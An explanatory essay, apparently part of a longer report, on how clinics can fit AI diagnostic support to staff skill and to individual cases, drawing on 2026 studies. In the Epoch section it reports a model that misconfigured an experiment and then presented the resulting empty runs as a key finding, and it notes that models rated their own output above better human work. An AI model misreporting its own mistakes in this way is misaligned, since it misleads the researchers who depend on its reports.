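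*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) calls the missing skill "AI interaction competence", the ability to state a goal, interpret an uncertain answer and refine the request. In that study of students, some training and guidance narrowed the differences between users without lowering average performance. For clinic staff who use the current model badly, an afternoon's training may therefore help more than a stronger model.

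Physical work poses a further problem. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025. The participants spent eight weeks attempting a set of laboratory tasks without human guidance. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

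So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7, which would mean some harm, to 2.6, a large gain. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, and the group with AI rated the AI's help lower as the weeks went on.

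The result was very different on computer-based biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI, and often approached or exceeded the models' own. This may be partly because users can copy a model's written answer directly, whereas in a laboratory they still have to carry it out by hand. Similarly, a model that outperforms a student at naming a disease may do little to help the student examine a patient in the clinic.

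### Accurate enough by which measure?

Even when the model answers alone, its accuracy depends on what counts as a success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, and they reached 100% when one success in four tries was enough.

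On the Carnegie Mellon matrix, the same models rate as moderate, good or excellent on the same questions, depending on the measure. The relevant measure depends partly on the user. Someone who can tell that an answer is wrong will ask again, and so get close to the 100%. A clinic that runs the model unattended on many similar cases should plan for roughly the 86%.

These figures exaggerate how often the best models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once. But the failures are real, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Users need no expertise to catch such mistakes if they look at the picture.

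In professional work, mistakes are harder to see. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that mostly studies trends in AI. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On one task, analysing a data centre, two models reached the level of a contractor.

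*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in October, in which the researchers graded the AI's work against lists of what they would require from a colleague. The two leading models of the time met 65% of the requirements, which the researchers still count as a failed task because a person would have to find and fix every fault. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An experienced researcher would suspect the set-up, but a new one might well have believed the finding.

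No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses them. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and the team now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes every task that a model masters, the test will always consist of tasks that models fail.

Epoch was also testing automation, and it used its own experts as the standard. A draft that meets 65% of their requirements may be far better than anything a beginner could write. Whether it helps the beginner depends on what happens with the requirements it doesn't meet.

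### Defer or check?

One argument is that stronger models have made matching obsolete. If the AI is better than the user at a task, she should follow its recommendation, and her own skill no longer matters. The theory of information overlap supports this argument, since above a certain AI precision, the AI alone does better than a user who double-counts evidence.

The results of Xu and colleagues also support deferring to the AI. Participants were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so choosing the better answer every time could have raised accuracy only from 69% to 78%. Choosing between the participants' and the model's answers by confidence gained just 0.4 points, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

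Deferring to the model is good advice for short questions on which someone has tested it. In those cases, a clinic could let the model answer alone and save the doctor's time.

Elsewhere the advice to defer is hard to follow. The consultants who trusted GPT-4 on the wrong problem were deferring to a model that had done well on other tasks. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study could not benefit from the model's 95% accuracy, because it performed worse when it relied on their descriptions of the symptoms. Someone who defers on a 20-statement letter accepts any mistakes in it.

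The other response is that the user's ability to check the output is now the quantity to match. The earlier condition for beating the AI alone can be rewritten to cover long outputs as well as yes-or-no answers. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *d* the share of its wrong outputs that the user puts right, and *f* the share of its right outputs that she spoils. She improves on the AI when

*d*/*f* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

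If the AI is right 95% of the time, she must be more than 19 times as likely to fix a wrong output as to spoil a right one. The formula doesn't include her unaided accuracy, but that accuracy affects both *d* and *f*. The table shows this for the clinic's three groups on a yes-or-no question. The assumptions are the same as before: mistakes are independent, and everybody follows 80% of the correct advice they disagree with and 40% of the wrong advice.

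| | Student (51%) | Junior doctor (68%) | Specialist (88%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs put right (*d*) | 31% | 41% | 53% |
| Right outputs spoiled (*f*) | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| Improves on any AI less accurate than | 76% | 86% | 96% |

As the model gets better, the student is the first who can no longer improve on its work, and the specialist is the last. They benefit from using it in roughly the reverse order. The clinic therefore has to decide separately who should get the AI's help and who should check its work.

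As in the recruiter example, people have less reason to check an AI as it improves, but how soon checking stops being worthwhile depends on what a mistake costs. If an AI is right 99% of the time and a mistake costs as much as 50 checks, even a perfect checker costs more than she saves. If a mistake costs as much as 1,000 checks, a checker who catches one error in ten breaks even. Expert checkers therefore stay worthwhile longest on tasks where mistakes are most expensive.

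Even where checking is worthwhile, experts who can check an AI's answers may not do so. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors made 736 skin-related decisions with and without a model that cited its sources. The researchers didn't tell them that some of the answers or citations were wrong. The model made the doctors more accurate overall, but they also relied on false advice.

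That experiment left out the roughly 11% of questions for which the model cited more than five passages, because reading all the passages would have taken too long. In ordinary use, a busy doctor is least likely to check the answers to those questions. Using another AI to check them is not yet a safe alternative, because the models that Hong tested rated their own output above better human work.

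The second position is therefore stronger when outputs are long and mistakes are serious, but a clinic can't infer *d* and *f* from a job title or an ordinary test score. The manager could measure them by planting known errors in a batch of the chatbot's letters, then counting how many each doctor corrects and how many sound statements each one makes worse.

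## Can support be fitted to the person and the case rather than to the task?

The guidelines put a task in one cell of a grid, so everyone who does the task gets the same answer. Suppose the clinic buys a model for a more routine diagnosis, and the model is right in 85% of cases. Working alone, students are right 65% of the time, junior doctors 85% and specialists 95%. When the model disagrees with them, all three groups switch to its answer 60% of the time if it is right and 40% of the time if it is wrong. If their mistakes are independent of the model's, the formula for joint accuracy gives these results:

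| | Students (65%) | Junior doctors (85%) | Specialists (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected, per 100 cases | 17.9 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| New mistakes caused, per 100 cases | 3.9 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Accuracy with AI support | 79.0% | 87.6% | 91.9% |
| Most accurate arrangement | AI alone | Doctor with AI | Specialist alone |

The students gain 14 points but would do better by copying the model. The junior doctors score higher with the model than they or the model do alone. The specialists lose three points, because the model is wrong in about three-quarters of the cases where it disagrees with them. Amin and colleagues call these three outcomes automation, complementarity and impairment.

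The weakest assumption is that all three groups follow right and wrong advice at the same rates. If specialists still followed 60% of the right advice but only 10% of the wrong advice, support would raise their accuracy to 96.1%. If they followed about 18% of the wrong advice, it would neither help nor hurt them. The students' result depends much less on this assumption. Even if they followed 60% of all advice, right or wrong, their accuracy would still reach 77%. The manager therefore needs to know how well her specialists judge advice before she decides whether to give them support, but she can be fairly confident that the students will gain.

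The evidence on whether experts judge advice better is mixed. In the Swedish eardrum study, the most experienced doctors judged it better than the others, but Berger and colleagues found no systematic differences between high and low performers in how they used advice.

### Withholding advice from some people, or on some cases

One way to fit support to the person is to give the model to students and junior doctors but not to specialists. This is easy, but it can lower performance by withholding advice from people who would benefit from it. In five datasets, Berger and colleagues could compare the same people with and without AI advice, and on average even the most accurate third did better with it.

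Another option is to show everyone the advice, but only on cases where it is likely to help. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, work out when to do this. For a case *x*, let *r*₀(*x*) be the chance that a user gets it wrong without the advice and *r*₁(*x*) the chance with it. The value of showing the advice is

VoI(*x*) = *r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*).

The best rule is to show the advice whenever this value is positive. If the system is limited in how often it may give advice, it should start with the cases where the value is highest. Nobody can observe both risks for the same person on the same case, so the researchers estimate them from some people who saw the advice and others who didn't.

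In a test of the rule on recorded decisions about whether emails were fraudulent, people were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% with advice on every email. With advice on only the most promising 30% or so, accuracy was about 81%. Showing advice on the emails that were hardest to classify never beat showing none, because advice doesn't necessarily help with hard cases.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 545 people, some of whom chose for themselves when to see the advice. On a task of naming objects in noisy pictures, people scored 80% when the learned rule chose for them and 77% when they chose for themselves. On the emails, there was no significant difference, and people followed 96% of the advice they had asked for but only 85% of the advice they had not. Even well-timed advice can therefore lose some of its benefit when people haven't asked for it.

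This method fits support to the case more than to the person. The rule predicts how an average user will respond, so a student and a specialist who open the same email get the same treatment.

Hiding bad advice also has side effects. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of the three. The researchers used the known correct diagnoses to hide all of the AI model's wrong predictions and a few of its right ones. In place of each hidden prediction, clinicians saw a message that the model deferred to them.

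| Conditions where the model was wrong or hidden | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its starting level but did not reduce missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had ticked a box to confirm that it wasn't one. Every clinician did the unaided cases first, so tiredness could explain part of the shortfall. But a real system would probably do worse than this one, because it can't identify which of its predictions are wrong.

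The effects also seemed to differ between clinicians. Physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have less training than physicians, lost 18 points when they saw wrong predictions and regained 13 when the system hid them, while physicians lost 10 and regained 2. Clinicians who had used decision-support software before recovered completely, but the others recovered only a quarter of their loss. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test these differences for significance, and the clinicians with software experience were older and more often physicians. Letting doctors practise with a model that sometimes withholds its prediction before they use it on patients would still be sensible.

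The explanation users get for why an AI withholds advice may also matter. In the experiment in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, people making personal finance choices read that the AI would give advice only when it was highly valuable. That gives them good reason to accept any advice that appears, which is dangerous if the occasions for giving it are poorly chosen.

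### Letting the AI's confidence do the sorting

A system can also show all its advice and mark how much to trust each piece. *Beyond Accuracy* tested this in an experiment where equally accurate AIs helped people to very different degrees. Participants watched coloured dots move down a screen and named the most common of four colours, before and after seeing an AI's answer.

The four AIs with 66% accuracy differed in the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This chance is 50% when confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, and 100% when it separates them perfectly.

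| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence | 50% | 76% | 89% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after advice from the 66% AI | 67% | 69% | 73% | 78% |

Under the accompanying theory, users should follow the AI only when its confidence implies that it is more likely to be right than they are. The same confidence display then works for everyone, without the manager having to sort users into groups, because specialists will require higher confidence than students before they follow the AI.

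By the same theory, if the chance in the table were 76%, a specialist who is right 95% of the time and uses the 85% model's confidence perfectly would reach 95.4%, and the student would reach 86%. If the chance were 99%, they would reach 98.5% and 93%. Informative confidence can therefore turn impairment into a gain, but the specialist gains much only if it is very informative.

Those are upper limits, because the participants learned the correct answer after each of 100 trials and so had plenty of chances to learn how reliable the AI's confidence was. Doctors often wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was correct, if they find out at all. The confidence of some models, such as GPT-5-mini in the tests by Xu and colleagues, is also of little use.

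### Changing the form of the advice

Support can take forms other than a recommendation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chose among four options: no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that reveals both. The task was to pick the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person.

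The program learned from the recorded choices of 142 people, who had received the forms of help more or less at random. It learned "offline", meaning that it didn't experiment on new users. For each situation, it estimated which form of help had led to the most correct answers. A situation combined the topic of the question, the user's knowledge so far, how much the user enjoyed thinking hard, and whether the AI was right.

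In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, users were more accurate with this program than when they always received a recommendation and explanation. In the first, people who enjoyed thinking hard were 75% accurate, compared with 71% for the AI alone and 59% for people alone. In the second, the group that enjoyed thinking hard less achieved complementarity, with 77% accuracy against the AI's 73%.

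However, the gain depends heavily on information that a clinic wouldn't have. The program used data on whether the AI was right on each question, and it mostly withheld help when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge this simplification, which they made to keep the experiment clean, but it means that their accuracy results show what ideally timed help could achieve. A real program would have to rely on the AI's own uncertainty.

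The results also provide weaker evidence for fitting help to the person than one might expect. When the aim was accuracy, the best forms of help did not differ significantly between people who enjoyed thinking hard and people who didn't. Most of the benefit seems to have come from fitting help to the case.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) fitted the advice to the user's trust in the AI, which changes within a single session. With a simulated AI's help, laypeople each answered 30 science questions and doctors each made 30 diagnoses. After every problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

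The researchers therefore had the AI give reasons for its answer when trust fell below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust rose above 8. Both changes improved decisions at those moments. Giving the supporting reasons every time made the doctors less accurate overall. A forced ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but a message that the AI was "thinking" did not reduce under-reliance.

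They repeated the test on laypeople with a real language model, the small and now dated Llama-3.1-8B. At moments of very low or very high trust, when the user and the model disagreed, accuracy rose from 58% to 68%. With 30 people in each group, the size of that gain is uncertain. The arguments can also change people's later trust, so the moments the researchers compared may not have been quite alike.

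In practice, it is hard to tell how much a user trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the course of the session, such as how often the AI had recently been right. Their best estimate correlated at only about 0.5 with the trust people reported, and none of the methods reliably detected very low or very high trust. A clinic would have to keep asking its doctors to rate their trust, and they might soon enter arbitrary numbers to get on with their work. Software that tracks trust could also be used to manipulate people, and the researchers want users to know when it is running.

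### Keeping the two answers apart

All these methods still leave one person to judge the AI's advice. Asking for the user's answer before showing the advice changes this slightly. It gives novices some unaided practice and records every disagreement, so the clinic can calculate how often each group follows right and wrong advice. But it doesn't make people good at using the advice. The German dermatologists who rated each skin lesion before seeing the AI's advice adopted the right answer in only 10% of the cases where the AI could have corrected them.

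Berger and colleagues go further with what they call a hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and the AI answer separately, and neither sees the other's answer.
2. If they agree, that answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person answers without seeing the AI's advice, and that answer decides the case.

To test it, they used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. These covered skin cancer, growths in the colon, deepfake videos, news headlines, online reviews and predictions of whether offenders would be arrested again. For each case, they tried every pair of people who had answered without AI and counted how often the tree produced the right answer. They compared this with the accuracy of people who had received AI advice in the usual way.

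The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points and by about 4.5 on average. In five datasets, the researchers could split people into thirds by unaided accuracy. The table shows the tree's lead over ordinary advice, in percentage points.

| Second person | Low performer first | Mid performer first | High performer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | +8.0 | +3.2 | +1.9 |
| Low performer | −1.0 | −3.3 | −2.9 |
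| Mid performer | +9.3 | +3.3 | +2.1 |
| High performer | +17.0 | +9.7 | +5.6 |

The choice of the second person matters more than the choice of the first. A clinic can let students make the first judgement and reserve its specialists for disagreements, but it shouldn't let a weak student settle those disagreements.

The tree works because people are too attached to their own answers. Users followed only 34% of the correct advice they disagreed with, while the second person in the tree independently sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. The tree does worse when the AI is wrong. Users with ordinary advice kept their correct answer in 80% of those cases, but the second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47%. The tree still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

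That 47% is also a reason not to assume that everyone's mistakes are independent. If they were, a tree with a specialist as second person would raise the students in the three-group example to 93%. In practice, people tend to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI, so the second person is least reliable on the cases where the clinic most needs her.

Luck probably also affected the results in the table by skill level, because the researchers sorted people by the same unaided answers they then fed into the tree. This would exaggerate the benefit of choosing a high performer as the second person.

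A bigger reservation is that the tree uses more labour. It brought in a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the ordinary advice it was compared with involved no second person. This would raise staffing costs at a clinic where one doctor reads each scan, but lower them at a screening service where two radiologists already read every scan.

Berger and colleagues also built their trees from recorded answers. A specialist may judge a case differently if she knows it reached her because a student and a model disagreed. Such simulations would have missed the change in behaviour among the clinicians who saw the model's deferral message.

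The last option is to let the AI decide. In the three-group example, this suits the students' cases, since the model alone is right 85% of the time and the students with support only 79%. The self-updating meta-analysis *AutoAnalysis* (2026) suggests that such cases are still common. In experiments that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The earlier review of 106 experiments found a gap of 0.23, which is within the new estimate's margin of error, so there is no sign that the gap has closed in newer studies.

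Accuracy isn't the only consideration. A guidebook from PAIR, Google's research group on people and AI, recommends automating work that people lack the ability to do, and keeping people in control when the stakes are high. A student's diagnosis meets both conditions, so the advice supports both automating it and keeping a person in control. If it has enough specialists, the clinic could resolve this conflict by having them take over the students' cases.

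### A checklist for the manager

The manager can turn this into a procedure:

1. Test the doctors and the model on the same cases, with known diagnoses, to see whether the model is right where the doctors are wrong.
2. Run a pilot in which doctors answer first, then see the advice, then give a final answer. For each group, work out how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.
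3. Weigh the errors by what they cost. In the example, the model corrects 2.6 of the specialists' mistakes per 100 cases and causes 5.7. If the corrected mistakes were all missed diseases and the new ones all false alarms, support would be worth having once a missed disease was more than about 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm.
4. Choose an arrangement for each group, and decide in advance what would change it. Google PAIR suggests agreeing on a figure that triggers action, such as checking the model if users reject more than 20% of its suggestions. For the clinic, a better trigger would be a rise in how often doctors follow wrong advice.
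5. Repeat the pilot after each model update.

The last step is easy to skip because a better model seems to need less checking. Suppose an update raises the model's accuracy from 85% to 95%, and everyone keeps switching at the same rates. Specialists with support now reach 96%, so a model that used to lower their accuracy now raises it. Junior doctors with support rise to 91.9%, but the model alone is now three points more accurate than they are. The best arrangement has changed for both groups, although neither has changed its behaviour. In practice, they may well start to check the model less, and the manager can find this out only by measuring again.

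### Cost, fairness and practice

Measuring all this takes many cases. In a 200-case pilot, a specialist who is right 95% of the time would be wrong in only eight or nine cases that the 85% model got right. If she followed the model's advice in 60% of those cases, the margin of error would be about 33 percentage points either way, too wide to base a decision about her on. Pooling results from ten specialists would reduce it to about ten points. A small clinic can therefore fit support to groups but rarely to individuals. The confirmation tree needs less data because it doesn't depend on how people respond to advice, but the clinic still has to know who is good enough to settle disagreements.

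Staff may also object to unequal treatment. If the clinic withheld the model from anyone who scored 90% or more on 200 cases, a doctor whose true accuracy was 88% would lose access about one time in five by chance. A doctor who is refused a tool her colleagues use may reasonably want to see the evidence, and a doctor whose employer scores her trust or her enjoyment of thinking may object to being scored at all. Rules about cases and showing everyone the AI's confidence both avoid most of these objections because they treat all staff alike, but they fit people who differ from the average less well.

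The most serious objection to a rule based on this year's accuracy is that it gives novices the most help, so they lose practice. Buçinca and colleagues tried to train their program to improve people's learning as well as their accuracy. In the first experiment, people who did not enjoy thinking hard learned more with the version built for learning than with the one built for accuracy. That difference did not appear in the second, larger experiment.

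In the second experiment, people in the same group learned more from explanations given without a recommendation than from explanations given with one, but they also made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. A clinic could accept those mistakes more easily in a training exercise than on a ward.

Working unaided has drawbacks too. If the students in the example did every fifth case without the model, their average accuracy would fall by about three points, from 79% to 76%. With the confirmation tree, they would answer every case unaided and a specialist would catch many of their errors, but they would learn little from this unless somebody told them afterwards which answers had been wrong. The specialists would also have to read about 40 of every 100 student cases, and the clinic may have bought the model to save that time.
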